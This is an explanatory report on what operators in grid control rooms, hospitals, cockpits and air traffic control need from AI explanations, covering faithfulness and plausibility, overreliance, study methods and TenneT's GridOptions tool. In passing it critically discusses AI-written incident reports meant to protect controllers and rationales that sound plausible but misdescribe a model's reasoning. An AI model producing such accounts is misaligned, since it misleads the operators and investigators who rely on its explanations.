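# What operators in safety-critical industries need from AI explanations

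## Operators, their decisions and the explanations they are shown

Explainable AI is the field of research that tries to show people why an AI model produced a particular output. Engineers use many of its methods to find faults in models. A growing number of these methods now reach operators, the trained professionals who make or supervise safety-critical decisions in real time. The main examples are grid operators, clinicians, pilots and air traffic controllers. The AI system that advises them, called a decision aid, may give a prediction, an alarm, a recommendation or a set of options, often with an explanation.

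According to *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?*, engineers mostly care about a model's inner workings, while clinicians care about the clinical relevance of its output. Operators seldom have time to study a model. They have to decide whether to act on one output, and the explanation has to fit how long that decision can wait, what they can find out without the AI, and who is accountable for the result.

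### Three decisions

Power on a grid follows the laws of physics and not a chosen route, so when one line fails, its load shifts to others at once. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the reliability standards for the continent's high-voltage grid. In NERC's *System Operating Limit Definition and Exceedance Clarification*, one worked example concerns a line that can carry 800 megavolt-amperes (MVA, a measure of power flow) in normal service, more than that for four hours, and up to 950 for only 15 minutes. The line is carrying 500 when equipment fails elsewhere, and the flow jumps to 925. The operator now has 15 minutes to bring it down. After that the overload could damage equipment, or the line could sag low enough to endanger the public. (Relays, the devices that disconnect equipment automatically, could end the matter sooner by tripping the line. NERC's *Determination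 of Practical Transmission Relaying Loadability Settings* calls for settings that leave the operator room to act.)

The operator can switch lines in or out to reroute the flow, shift generation from one power station to another or, as a last resort, cut off customers. Switching is quick, but starting up generation can take hours, according to *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (Marot, Rozier and colleagues, 2020). By their account, operators today mostly search for a remedy by hand, drawing on experience, and then try it in a simulation tool that calculates where the power would go. The simulation is an unusually good independent check. NERC's *Transmission Operations* makes the Transmission Operator, which is the organization rather than the person at the desk, responsible for keeping the grid reliable. Marot and colleagues, who work for the French grid company RTE, hold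 that the people in the control room must stay responsible even when they have an AI assistant.

When a patient arrives at hospital struggling to breathe, the cause may be pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD, a lasting narrowing of the airways), and the treatments differ. *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (PSNet, 2024) summarizes a trial that Jabbour, Fouhey, Shepard and colleagues built around this choice. A very sick patient may need treatment within minutes, before the test results are back, while a more stable one leaves the clinician hours to decide. The clinician can examine the patient, look at the X-ray, order blood tests and watch how the patient responds to a first treatment. Unlike the grid operator, though, the clinician can't test a decision in a simulator first. The treating clinician generally answers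 for the diagnosis to a professional regulator and sometimes to a court, though the hospital's share of the liability varies by country.

When pilots cannot reach the airport they planned for, they have to choose another, a decision known as a diversion. *Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with three such cases: an engine fails on the climb out of Geneva, a passenger has a suspected heart attack over the sea between Tenerife and the European mainland, and Hamburg airport closes about an hour before landing. Pilots have almost no time to decide in the heart attack case and plenty when the airport closes, although fuel always limits how long they can deliberate. One pilot described a structured decision procedure that could take hours when "you only have fuel for half an hour". The information pilots need is spread across several sources. They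 can check runway length, weather, flying time, remaining fuel and official notices of closures, and they can radio air traffic control or their company.

Responsibility is clearest in the cockpit. Under US law, the pilot in command is directly responsible for the aircraft, has final authority over it, and may break the flight rules as far as an emergency requires (eCFR, *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*). *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) places ultimate responsibility for operational safety in air traffic with the human planners and controllers.

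### What an explanation can look like

A hypothetical patient makes the common forms of explanation easier to compare. A 74-year-old man with a history of smoking is short of breath and has swollen ankles and a normal temperature. A decision aid analyzes his chart and chest X-ray and ranks heart failure as the most likely diagnosis.

| Form | What the clinician sees |
|---|---|
| Confidence score | Heart failure 81%, pneumonia 13%, COPD 6% |
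| Feature attribution | Swollen ankles +0.30, normal temperature +0.12, smoking −0.08; on the X-ray, a heat map that glows over the heart and lower lungs |
| Similar cases | X-rays and final diagnoses of four earlier patients, three with heart failure and one with pneumonia |
| Contrastive explanation | Heart failure and not pneumonia, because he has no fever and both lungs show fluid; a fever and a shadow on one side would have changed the output to pneumonia |
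| Options with evidence for and against | All three diagnoses, each with the findings that support it and those that count against it, and no recommendation |
| Text rationale | A sentence or two in ordinary language: an enlarged heart, swollen ankles and no fever suggest fluid backing up from a failing heart |

A confidence score gives no reasons, and it is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that about 81 of every 100 patients who get a score of 81% have heart failure. Good calibration is hard to achieve. Zhang and colleagues note that a model can be wrong with high confidence.

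Feature attribution scores each input by how much it contributed to the output, and a heat map does the same for the regions of an image. *Explainable transfer learning ensemble AI model for lung ultrasound pneumothorax detection* describes a typical heat map for detecting a collapsed lung, in which a technique called Grad-CAM++ highlights the parts of the scan that most influenced the classification, averaged over five models. A heat map shows only location, so a highlighted heart could mean that a model responded to an enlarged heart or to a pacemaker.

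Similar-case explanations show past examples that the model treats as similar to the present one, though a clinician might group them differently. A contrastive explanation gives the reasons for choosing one option over a named alternative, so it suits an operator who already has a rival answer in mind. Some tools replace the single recommendation with several options and the evidence for and against each. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe one such tool, GridOptions, which gives grid operators several plans for relieving congestion and lists the advantages and disadvantages of each. The information it displays is largely about the grid, with very little about the model. Language models generate text rationales, which can imitate any of the other kinds of explanation.

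Most attributions and heat maps are post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after the model has given its output. The alternative is an interpretable model, which is simple enough that people can read its rules or terms as the explanation. An example would be a score that adds two points for swollen ankles and one for a normal temperature.

### Faithful, plausible, checkable

Those six displays could look equally good on a screen but differ greatly in value. Three properties matter, and they are easy to confuse.

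An explanation can be faithful, plausible or checkable, and it can have any one of these properties without the other two. A faithful explanation correctly describes what made the model produce its output. A plausible one sounds right to the reader, whether or not it is faithful. A checkable one makes claims about the patient, the aircraft or the grid that the operator can verify without trusting the model. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg distinguish faithfulness from plausibility and call it dangerous to conflate them. Their *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) treats the pursuit of plausibility for its own sake as an ethical issue.

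Faithfulness alone does not make an explanation useful to an operator. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives the example of printing out every numerical weight of a large linear model. The printout would be a perfectly accurate account of how the model reached its output, but no clinician would find it convincing or be able to use it to confirm a diagnosis.

When a second program learns to write explanations from human examples, one of Jacovi and Goldberg's cases, its explanations are likely to be plausible without being true of the model. Suppose the model called the invented patient's illness heart failure because of the make of the X-ray machine, and the text rationale beside it reads "overall picture typical of cardiac disease". The rationale sounds like something a colleague would write, but it has nothing to do with the cause of the output and is too vague to check.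 *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) warns that such explanations can deceive users about how a model behaves. Language models make the problem worse. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that the way developers train them favors convincing explanations over ones that are true of the model.

In the earlier example of the overloaded line, an explanation could be checkable without being plausible or faithful. Suppose a decision aid proposes opening a second, healthy line and explains that this will reduce the flow on the first to 780 MVA. To a new operator, that sounds backwards. The explanation is also unfaithful if the model picked the action because it resembled past solutions and a separate program calculated the figure afterwards. But the operator can run the simulation, see 780 MVA and act. *Power Grid Congestion Management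 via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (2022) describes a demonstration built for this kind of check. It ranks switching actions in under a second, and the operator can test each one in a load-flow simulation before choosing.

An operator can confirm that an explanation's claim is true without learning whether the model's conclusion is correct. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model that predicted deaths in intensive care partly from whether a priest had visited. A clinician could confirm the visit from the chart and still know nothing more about the patient's heart or lungs. The explanation is still useful because it reveals the cue, so a hospital can ask what happens to the predictions if visiting habits change. However, revealing a model's cues does not guarantee that clinicians will avoid its errors. In Jabbour and colleagues' trial, the explanations of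 deliberately biased models highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density, but clinicians' performance did not recover, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

Fok and Weld argue that for a single decision, an explanation helps only as far as it lets a person verify the AI's answer, and its faithfulness is largely irrelevant. They use the example of a maze. An AI that only reports a way through gives a person nothing to check, but if it draws the path, anyone can trace it in seconds. They sorted 29 results from earlier experiments by whether the explanation allowed this kind of verification. In all five where it did, the person and the AI together beat either one alone. In 21 of the other 24, they did not. In the remaining three they did, but they did as well when the person saw only the AI's recommendation and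 confidence score.

The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld sorted the studies themselves, and the five successes involved mazes and question-answering, not work in a hospital ward or control room. Verification can also be incomplete, since a simulation can prove that a switching action relieves the line but cannot rule out a better action. Many medical judgments cannot be proved quickly at all. Fok and Weld also grant that people may learn over time from faithful explanations what an AI can and cannot do. This matters more for operators than for the volunteers in most experiments, because an operator may use the same tool for years.

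Faithfulness is also difficult to assess because nobody can observe it directly. Researchers rely on indirect tests that can disagree, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still counts the validation of faithfulness as an open problem. Plausibility is much easier to measure because researchers can ask people.

### Relying too much and too little

Overreliance means following the AI when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. If the invented patient has pneumonia, a clinician who accepts the AI's diagnosis of heart failure has over-relied. If he does have heart failure, a clinician who overrules the AI and treats him for pneumonia has under-relied. A good explanation should reduce both errors. One that merely reassures the operator will reduce underreliance but increase overreliance. If the AI is usually right, the average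 result can then improve while results get worse in the dangerous cases where the AI is wrong.

Fok and Weld object that these definitions rely on hindsight. Someone who is right 60% of the time and defers to an AI that is right 99.999% of the time has behaved sensibly, even on the rare occasion when the AI fails. They would rather ask whether the person deferred to whichever party was more likely to be right. Their objection is fair when assigning blame, but the simpler definitions remain useful for testing an explanation, since an experimenter can plant an error and count how many people follow it. That method requires a known right answer. Zhang and colleagues observe that most diversions have none, so a trial with pilots has to define a mistake in some other way.

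### What different studies can show

Evidence about explanations comes from four kinds of study. For anyone who must approve a system, the strongest evidence comes from studies that follow a deployed tool in real work, because only these studies include interruptions, habits formed over months and actual consequences together. They still need a comparison group to separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the tool.

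Few studies have examined deployed tools. Leyli-abadi and colleagues call GridOptions one of the first AI decision aids in a grid control room and say such deployment is still at a very early stage. In medical imaging, where heat maps are common, *HyRA-CXR* reports that very few studies have measured whether the maps match the areas radiologists focus on or help radiologists catch errors.

In a simulator study, Zhang and colleagues gave 32 professional pilots the three emergencies described above in a simulated Airbus A320 with a real sidestick and throttle. The pilots had to name an airport but not fly there. A simulator lets researchers stage rare events on demand, which is useful because half of these pilots had carried out no more than one or two diversions in their careers. It also lets researchers plant a flaw in the advice, which would be unacceptable with passengers aboard. But simulator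 studies don't measure real outcomes. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, in which doctors interviewed a simulated patient by voice, measured the doctors' performance and not anyone's health.

In a vignette trial, such as Jabbour and colleagues', professionals judge written or pictured cases with no real patient or system at stake. The Hospitalist reports that 226 clinicians in that trial saw AI predictions with explanations and 231 saw them without. Few simulator studies could be that large. Random assignment on that scale can show that an explanation changed people's judgments. Kim, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Physician's Perspectives on AI in Health Care*, recommend the method for testing ideas before a hospital installs anything. However, participants have less to go on than they would at work, because they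 decide from a page and can't go back and examine the patient.

Interviews are the weakest evidence that an explanation works, although they are often the best way to learn what operators are trying to do. People can describe what they look for and what annoys them, but they are poor judges of whether an explanation improved their decisions. Fok and Weld cite several experiments in which explanations made people more confident or made the AI seem more useful, and note that this does not necessarily mean people made better decisions.

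Much of the evidence about professionals therefore comes from simulations, and much of the wider literature does not involve professionals. Zhang and colleagues report that most experiments on AI-assisted decisions give simple artificial tasks to lay people, who have neither the knowledge an operator would use to check the AI nor an operator's reasons to worry about being wrong.

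## Finding out what an operator needs to know

Asking operators what they want explained can fail. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues, 2025) reports an 18-month study of a team at a hospital in Trondheim, Norway. The team had built a model that estimates an infant's risk of cerebral palsy, a lasting disorder of movement, from a three-minute video. The developers began by asking the clinicians what explanation would lead them to trust the model. The clinicians could not say, even when shown mock-ups, and they found the exercise an interruption because they had real patients on their minds.

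The developers then showed the clinicians predictions without explanations and noted what they asked. To limit the effect on treatment, they did this only after the clinicians had decided on each infant's care. The developers learned nothing from the first infant, because the model put the risk at 1% and the clinicians agreed. The model also gave the second infant a 1% risk, but the clinicians had noticed some slightly worrying signs. Their specialist asked to see what the model had detected in the video, to find out whether they were "thinking alike".

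The clinician wanted something to compare with her own judgment. To learn how clinicians formed that judgment, the developers watched them work for three days. One clinician persuaded two doubtful colleagues by replaying the same ten seconds of video and pointing, saying very little about what she saw. This gave the developers the idea for a graph of the model's risk estimate in each five-second window. When the model gave the third infant a risk of 8%, the clinicians turned first to the last half-minute, where the estimate rose. They saw a clenched fist, which they thought usually meant little without other signs.

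The graph shows where in the video the estimate rose but not why. The clinicians inferred that the clenched fist was the reason, but the model may have responded to something else. Sporsem and colleagues warn of an "illusion of understanding", in which clinicians come to believe that the model reasons as they do and check it less carefully.

### Watching the work and listing the questions

Taken with other studies of operators, the Trondheim experience suggests a procedure:

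1. Watch operators do the job as they do it now, before anyone installs a decision aid.
2. Ask them to think aloud, which means saying what they are looking at and considering while they work.
3. Break the decision into steps. For each step, write down what the operator asks, where the answer comes from, and whether the operator could get it without the AI.
4. Next to each question, note how long the operator has before the answer stops being useful.
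5. Show operators a bare prototype and keep two lists, one of what they say they would like and one of what they look at, ask for or act on.

For the overloaded power line in the earlier example, the notes might start with the operator asking whether the reading is real and comparing it with another instrument. The operator might then ask what failed, and phone the neighbouring grid company to find out whether it is already responding. Next, the operator might run a simulation to see what opening a particular line would do to the flow. The operator has only 15 minutes to do all of this and to read any explanation of why the model recommends one switching action over another.

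Rare events such as engine failures are hard to observe directly, but designers can study them with the Critical Decision Method, a structured interview about one real incident. In *Resilience Through Appropriation*, Zhang, Storath and colleagues (2023) used a shortened version with eight professional pilots. This study came before the simulator experiment described above. Each pilot recalled a difficult diversion, or a simulator exercise if they had never flown one. The researchers sketched a timeline as the pilot talked and asked the pilot to correct it. They then asked what information the pilot had used, what the goals were and how the pilot had made the decision. The interview took half an hour, and the pilots spent the rest of the two-hour session discussing two mock-ups of a decision aid.

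People tend to remember incidents as more orderly than they were, so recordings are better where they exist. After a blackout hit parts of the United States and Canada on August 14, 2003, transcripts of that day's control-room telephone calls became public. In *Human Factors for Situation Assessment in Power Grid Operations*, Guttromson, Greitzer and colleagues (2007) reviewed 619 pages of these transcripts, which included more than 400 speakers from over 50 organizations. They closely analyzed nine conversations that represented frequent activities, and also drew on interviews with operators and other experts. The people on the calls weren't shaping their words for a researcher, but transcripts include only what people said aloud, so they miss actions such as an operator glancing at a screen.

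### When an operator will read an explanation

Two theories of how experts work help to predict whether an operator will look at an explanation at all.

Mica Endsley's widely used definition of situation awareness has three levels: perceiving what is in the environment, comprehending what it means, and projecting what will happen next. The grid operator perceives that a line is carrying 925 MVA, comprehends that it can do so for only 15 minutes, and projects what will follow if nobody acts. An explanation is useful when it provides the level of awareness the operator lacks. A feature attribution that ranks the readings behind an alarm can point the operator to a missed reading, but it does little to help someone who has already seen them all work out what the grid will do next.

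Guttromson and colleagues think this approach encourages hindsight. Investigators who know how an incident ended can always find something the operator "failed" to perceive, and the usual remedy is to display more data. They prefer to study sensemaking, the process by which people build a workable story out of ambiguous signs, and to ask why the operator's story seemed right at the time. For someone designing an explanation, asking operators "What did you think was going on?" will therefore bring out more than asking "What did you miss?"

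Recognition-primed decision-making is Gary Klein's account of how experts choose under pressure. As Zhang and colleagues summarize it, an expert recognizes the situation as a familiar kind, and one suitable action comes to mind. The expert imagines carrying it out and adopts it if it seems to work. The expert looks for another action only if the first has a flaw, and so may never compare several options side by side. In *Generative AI for Grid Operations*, a set of slides from the US National Laboratory of the Rockies, Kroposki applies the same model to the control room. After an alarm, the operator identifies a similar past case, runs a simulation, and then sends new instructions to the power stations.

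If this account is right, operators will mostly ignore an explanation of advice they already agree with. They will want one when the situation is unfamiliar, when their own plan runs into trouble, or when the aid contradicts them and they have time to find out why. *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?* (Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues, 2025) reports much the same pattern among eight licensed air traffic controllers. Seven said they would need no explanation when the AI's advice matched their own assessment, and the eighth wanted one on demand, for when there was time to read it. Half wanted an explanation when they disagreed with the AI.

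If the operator and the AI make the same mistake, the operator sees agreement and has no reason to open the explanation, however faithful it is. Designers worried about shared mistakes need another safeguard, such as an automatic simulation of every action before anyone carries it out.

The time available matters as much as agreement. The pilots told Zhang and colleagues that in urgent situations they mostly check whether the first available airport is feasible. With more time, they compare several airports and also consider the airline's operational concerns. Without being prompted, all eight mentioned FOR-DEC, a procedure in which the crew reviews the facts, options, and risks and benefits, then decides, acts and checks the result. A table comparing five airports fits that procedure when the destination closes an hour before arrival, but fits poorly when a passenger is having a heart attack.

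Grid operators face the same variation over longer periods. *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support* (Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos, 2026) describes two think-aloud sessions with senior and regional operators in the control room of the Dutch grid company TenneT. In these sessions, decisions depended heavily on how certain the forecasts were and how much time was left. As the moment of action approaches, forecasts become more certain but operators have less time.

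A day ahead, weather forecasts may point to overloads on different lines, so it is too early to commit to a plan. Operators need to know how the forecasts differ and whether any one remedy would work under more than one of them. During the day, they prepare a staggered set of plans and weigh cost against risk. GridOptions, the TenneT tool evaluated in the next section, covers this period. In real time, operators need a single plan that will restore a safe state. Koster and colleagues propose a design for this case in which the operator limits the AI's search to one region and a few minutes, and gets back results with their trade-offs.

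The proposed designs are sketches based on two sessions at one company, and nobody yet knows whether they improve decisions. Still, the sessions give a good reason not to show operators the same explanation at all times. A comparison of forecasts that is useful before a line fails would be clutter afterward.

Kroposki's slides identify emergency operation as the time when operators have the "greatest need for assistance", but it is also when they have the least time to read. Four of the eight pilots said they would need to become familiar with the aid in normal flight before they could rely on it in an emergency. One had flown only four or five diversions in twelve years, too few to learn a tool that appears only when something goes wrong. Part of the explaining therefore has to happen in training and during quiet hours.

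### The questions operators ask

On the day of the 2003 blackout, grid operators kept phoning their neighbours to ask about line flows, outages and voltages. According to Guttromson and colleagues, they could in most cases have found this information on displays or in other data sources. They called because they had reasons to doubt what they saw. The figures might be wrong through human or machine error, estimated instead of measured, or out of date. At MISO, a large grid coordinator, the program that estimated the state of the network was not running properly that day, and nobody discovered this for several hours. A colleague in another control room might have caught the error, which a second screen fed by the same program would have repeated.

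The operators also phoned about things that no sensor records, such as what a neighbour had decided, had already started or was about to do. Guttromson and colleagues believe that these calls would continue even if every control room had complete data. An AI that has data only on power flows can explain its advice faithfully without telling the operator what a neighbour is doing or planning, so the design should leave the operator time to phone.

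Pilots had mixed feelings about checking the AI itself. Seven of the eight told Zhang and colleagues that they had to be able to rely on an aid, and they did not want to work out whether it was correct in the middle of a decision. One said that doing so would take more attention than deciding alone. Yet six said they would double-check its output, and five said they would make up their own minds before consulting it. Zhang and colleagues reconcile these answers by suggesting that the pilots knew no aid could foresee everything, but wanted to fit its information into their own decision without supervising it becoming their main task.

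The pilots wanted to know what counted for or against an airport in a particular assessment. Individual pilots also asked how old the data were and for a link to the source. None of them asked how the system worked. Some of the facts they might need are obscure. For example, if the landing gear will not come down, the crew may want an airport whose fire service can lay foam on the runway. The pilot who gave this example did not believe that any system could cover every such need.

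Whether the controllers wanted an explanation depended on what they would use it for. Fennedy and colleagues asked each of them to imagine a busy sector in which an AI detects a conflict between aircraft and proposes turning one and changing another's altitude. The researchers then went through 11 possible goals for an explanation. All eight controllers wanted one to help them write a report afterwards, and seven wanted one to justify the decision to a supervisor. Six wanted one to learn from the AI, and six to understand why it had treated two similar conflicts differently.

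When the controllers ranked the 11 goals by importance, however, reports and communication with supervisors came last, and making sure the advice was safe came first. The differences in ranking were not statistically significant with so few people. Still, a designer who only counted requests would build a reporting tool, although the controllers thought reporting had little to do with the quality of live control.

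Explanations written for the record can also mislead the people who later investigate an incident. Two controllers liked the idea that the AI could write up an incident in a way that protected them. A text rationale written for that purpose only has to be plausible, so it may misdescribe why the model gave its advice.

Clinicians have asked for more information about the model than pilots or controllers did. Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2019) interviewed ten intensive care and emergency doctors at a children's hospital in Toronto for *What Clinicians Want*. The intensive care doctors imagined an alarm warning of an imminent cardiac arrest that they had not suspected. The emergency doctors imagined a model ranking a patient who looked well as high-risk. Both groups wanted to know which variables had driven the prediction, how certain it was, and what change in the patient had led to it.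 They also wanted to know where the model might fall short, for instance because it had not used part of the patient's history. They would accept an imperfect model if they could understand why it underperformed.

These doctors did not find similar cases appealing under time pressure, though they saw some value in them for diagnosis. Patients can reach the same outcome by very different routes, so "similar" has to be defined. The doctors also had no use for accurate information that didn't affect what they would do next. For example, learning that age was an important factor doesn't help if the next step is the same at every age.

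Later studies have found many of the same wishes. Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, interviewed 14 doctors and nurses in Australian intensive care units. The clinicians asked for trends in vital signs, some measure of certainty, and explanations that were short and optional. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) reports a survey of 19 medical providers about blood transfusion for severe bleeding. Seventeen wanted to see the recommended intervention, 15 wanted the probability that the patient would receive it, and 15 wanted the patient information behind the model's output. Only three wanted details of how developers had built the model, and only three wanted its performance record.

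That last figure and the Toronto doctors' interest in a model's weak points concern different requests, though they seem to conflict. A doctor can learn little about a particular patient from an overall accuracy figure, but might act differently on learning that the model has no record of that patient's earlier admissions. The Toronto doctors said that standard accuracy measures mattered when they first took up a tool, but that afterwards they cared about whether it kept being right about their own patients.

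Clinicians may also want the AI to help them evaluate plans they are already considering. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026) reports that the clinicians it studied saw this as the AI's ideal role. Where guidelines settled the matter, they wanted confirmation and no new information, and one said that a match gives "an extra level of confidence". But confirmation is useful only if the AI would have objected to a bad plan.

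The same six questions recur across these occupations, some about the model and others about the patient, the aircraft or the grid.

| The operator's question | Who raised it | About the model or the world? | What could answer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changed? | Intensive care staff in both interview studies; grid operators on the phone in 2003 | The world. It also concerns the model if the display claims that the change caused the alarm | A trend line, a list of recent events |
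| What happens if I act? | Controllers, who suggested a button to show the outcome; TenneT operators | The world | A simulation, or a forecast of fuel, flow or separation between aircraft |
| How sure is it? | Clinicians in Toronto and Australia | The model | A calibrated confidence score |
| Where does the tool fail? | Clinicians in Toronto; the undetected MISO fault shows why it matters | The model | Known weak points, a warning that the tool is not working |
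| What did it not see? | Pilots, clinicians in Toronto and Australia | Both: the model's inputs, compared with the real situation | A list of the data used, with their age, and of what is missing |
| Why not my plan? | Controllers who disagreed with the advice | The model, though the operator can check some reasons against the world | A contrastive explanation |

An engineer could answer the first two questions without examining the model's internals, provided the display includes no claims about what drove the output. Trend lines and simulations can also be checked, so they are the safest place to start. Answering the question about missing data doesn't require interpretability research either, only an accurate record of what went into the model. That question may be the most useful of the six, because the answer shows operators where their own knowledge is more valuable than the machine's.

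The other three need a truthful account of the model, which operators have little means of checking in the time they have. A calibrated score and a list of weak points both require testing on past cases. "Why not my plan?" is the hardest because the answer has to describe how the model compared two options, and most people who ask will accept a reason that merely sounds sensible.

### Whether operators know what helps them

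These findings come largely from interviews and warrant caution, because many interviewees were imagining a tool they had never used. Eleven of the 14 Australian clinicians had experience with decision aids, but none of those aids used AI. Rahman and colleagues' conclusion that clinicians need explanations less as they gain familiarity is an expectation, since the study did not follow anyone over time.

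The way researchers word a question can also influence the answer. In Toronto, Tonekaboni and colleagues described particular features to the doctors and asked whether they would find them helpful. Saying yes is easy in an interview, where extra information doesn't compete for a doctor's attention. Their last question was better because it asked which of the options would be most useful and actionable in the scenario. Making doctors choose introduces at least some of the competition for attention they face on a ward.

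People's preferences may also depend more on appearance than on function. Zhang and colleagues showed their pilots one mock-up that ranked airports and another that flagged risks throughout the flight. Five preferred the ranking and two the flags. But half of the pilots said they noticed no big difference in what the two could do, and the ranking won partly because its screen was less cluttered. Five pilots praised the chance to plan ahead, which only the less popular design offered, so a manufacturer that went by the vote alone would have dropped a feature that most of the pilots liked. Finding out whether either approach leads to better decisions required an experiment, which the later study with 32 pilots provided.

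More worrying for safety, people seem to like explanations that agree with them. Rahman and colleagues showed clinicians alarms with explanations from two methods that disagreed. For one patient, the first method's main factor matched the vital sign that had set off the alarm, but none of the second method's factors did. Such conflicts didn't much trouble the clinicians as long as the alarm was right, because they would examine the patient anyway. But they did prefer plausible explanations, meaning ones that fitted their own picture of the patient. Because every alarm in the exercise was correct, the study can't show how a convincing explanation would affect clinicians' response to a false alarm.

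Controllers have sometimes rejected explanations once they saw them. Fennedy and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which controllers preferred the version of a tool without explanations. In another study, controllers complained that the factors displayed had no operational relevance. Perhaps the controllers disliked those particular explanations and would have welcomed better ones. Either way, whether someone says they would want an explanation does not reliably predict how they will react to the one they are shown.

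Interviews are still useful for learning what explanations people need. Sporsem and colleagues cite a comparison that found them more efficient for this than surveys or focus groups, though it did not test observation. Interviews can also uncover reasons that observation would miss. A researcher who only watched a pilot double-check a runway length would not learn whether the pilot distrusted the AI or was just following procedure. Pilots, controllers and clinicians in several countries also raise very similar questions, so the questions are unlikely to be mere products of the interviews. What people say they want is a reasonable guide to the questions an explanation should answer, though a much weaker guide to the form it should take.

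Observation has limits too, as the case of the eighth infant in Trondheim showed. The model estimated a 76% risk of cerebral palsy, while the clinicians thought the risk was low. The specialist's first thought was "what did I miss?" She watched the video again and assessed the infant's movements further, and the child did not do well on that assessment. The clinicians still saw no clear signs of cerebral palsy, but they decided to watch the child more closely.

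The developers reasonably counted this as a success, because the clinicians had taken the prediction seriously without deferring to it. But Sporsem and colleagues also warn that clinicians may assume they have missed something when they should be questioning the AI, and the specialist's first reaction would have been the same if the model had been wrong. Their study recorded how three clinicians used the graph with seven infants, and did not measure whether the graph made their judgments more accurate.

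## Explaining a recommended action in grid and plant control rooms

Many decision aids give the operator one answer to accept or reject. TenneT's planning tool, GridOptions, instead shows how heavily the power lines would be loaded under each of several plans, so the operator can compare consequences.

### How GridOptions produces its plans

*GridOptions Tool* (Viebahn, Kop and colleagues) describes the tool's first version, which covers nine substations in part of the Dutch 110-kilovolt grid. Inside a substation, lines connect to metal bars called busbars, and switches called couplers join the bars. Opening a coupler splits the substation into separate electrical nodes, which changes how power flows through the surrounding lines. This costs far less than paying power stations to change their output. But with several settings for each of the nine substations over 24 hours, there are far more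 combinations than anyone could try by hand.

The full method has five steps:

1. For each hour of the coming day, a fast approximate calculation takes the forecast of supply and demand and works out the load on every line under each possible arrangement of couplers. It covers both the intact grid and the loss of any single component, because the grid has to survive one failure.
2. A filter discards arrangements that would overload a line and favors those that stay safe for many hours.
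3. An optimizer strings the remaining arrangements into plans for the whole day. It balances low loading against little switching and few open couplers, and repeats the search with many different weightings of these goals.
4. The tool groups similar plans and picks a few from each group, which leaves about 20 to 30.
5. The simulator that operators already use recalculates the loads for those plans more exactly, and the results go on the screen.

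The main screen compares plans hour by hour. A shortened version with invented figures might look like this:

| Plan | Highest line loading if one component fails, 08:00 | 12:00 | 16:00 | Substations switched | Couplers open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave all couplers closed | 94% | 121% | 112% | 0 | 0 |
| Plan A | 90% | 98% | 102% | 2 | 2 |
| Plan B | 88% | 91% | 93% | 5 | 3 |

An operator may have to choose between two plans. Plan A would push a line to 102% of its limit at 16:00, but only if another component failed first. Plan B avoids that risk but takes more switching. In *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, a master's thesis based partly on two half-shifts of observation in a TenneT control room, Koster (2025) reports that operators sometimes accept a risk like plan A's for a while. The choice depends on how the operator weighs the risk against the extra switching, and on facts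 the tool may not have, such as a crew working in one of the substations.

The operator can check these figures by simulating the same case again, but they don't show why the search kept plan A and dropped thousands of others. The first version of GridOptions relied on calculation and optimization, so it had no trained model to explain. Viebahn and colleagues list machine learning only as a possible way to speed up later versions. GridOptions is therefore a good example of how to present a recommended action, but not of how to explain a neural network's choice.

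The developers also found that a new set of plans every day could be too much for operators, who have to understand an unfamiliar plan thoroughly before using it on a real grid. The full search was slow as well. The first deployment therefore used the same shortlist each day and recalculated only the line loadings. TenneT planned to revise the list about once a month, after going through new plans with the operators.

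### From forecast to substation drawing

Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025), in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, recorded three operators using GridOptions and divided what they did into 20 steps.

To check the next day for congestion, the operator opens the tool and chooses which forecast data to load. The first table shows the day with every coupler closed, the arrangement operators prefer when it is safe. The operator looks for hours with overloads, then opens a more detailed table to see which parts of the grid are affected and how badly.

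The operator doesn't decide that the grid needs a remedy until step 11, and then adds the tool's plans to the table. The operator picks the most promising plan and reopens the detailed table to see how that plan would affect the lines that were in trouble. The last two steps are to open a drawing of the substation and read off the exact switches to operate. Operators sometimes skipped these steps because they knew the switching by heart.

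The operator therefore assesses the problem before seeing any solution. A designer could present things in the same order even for an aid that gives a single recommendation. This takes a little time but gives the operator a chance to form a view before seeing the advice.

### Evaluative AI

Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues describe GridOptions as a form of "evaluative AI", an idea from the computer scientist Tim Miller. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), Miller describes two hypothetical friends with good judgment. Bluster always says what the right decision is and defends it, even when unsure. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you the evidence for and against it. Miller argues that most decision aids that explain their recommendations are like Bluster, and that people would decide better with aids like Prudence.

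One reason is that people tend to fixate on a recommendation or dismiss it, and an explanation that only justifies the recommendation won't help them find its faults. Miller thinks even contrastive explanations have this weakness, because they give reasons for the AI's choice and against the alternative, but not reasons against the AI's choice or for the alternative. The other reason is that experts already work by forming a hypothesis and testing it. Miller cites a study of trainee anesthesiologists in which those who fixated on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about every option did not do much better. The best performers jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it.

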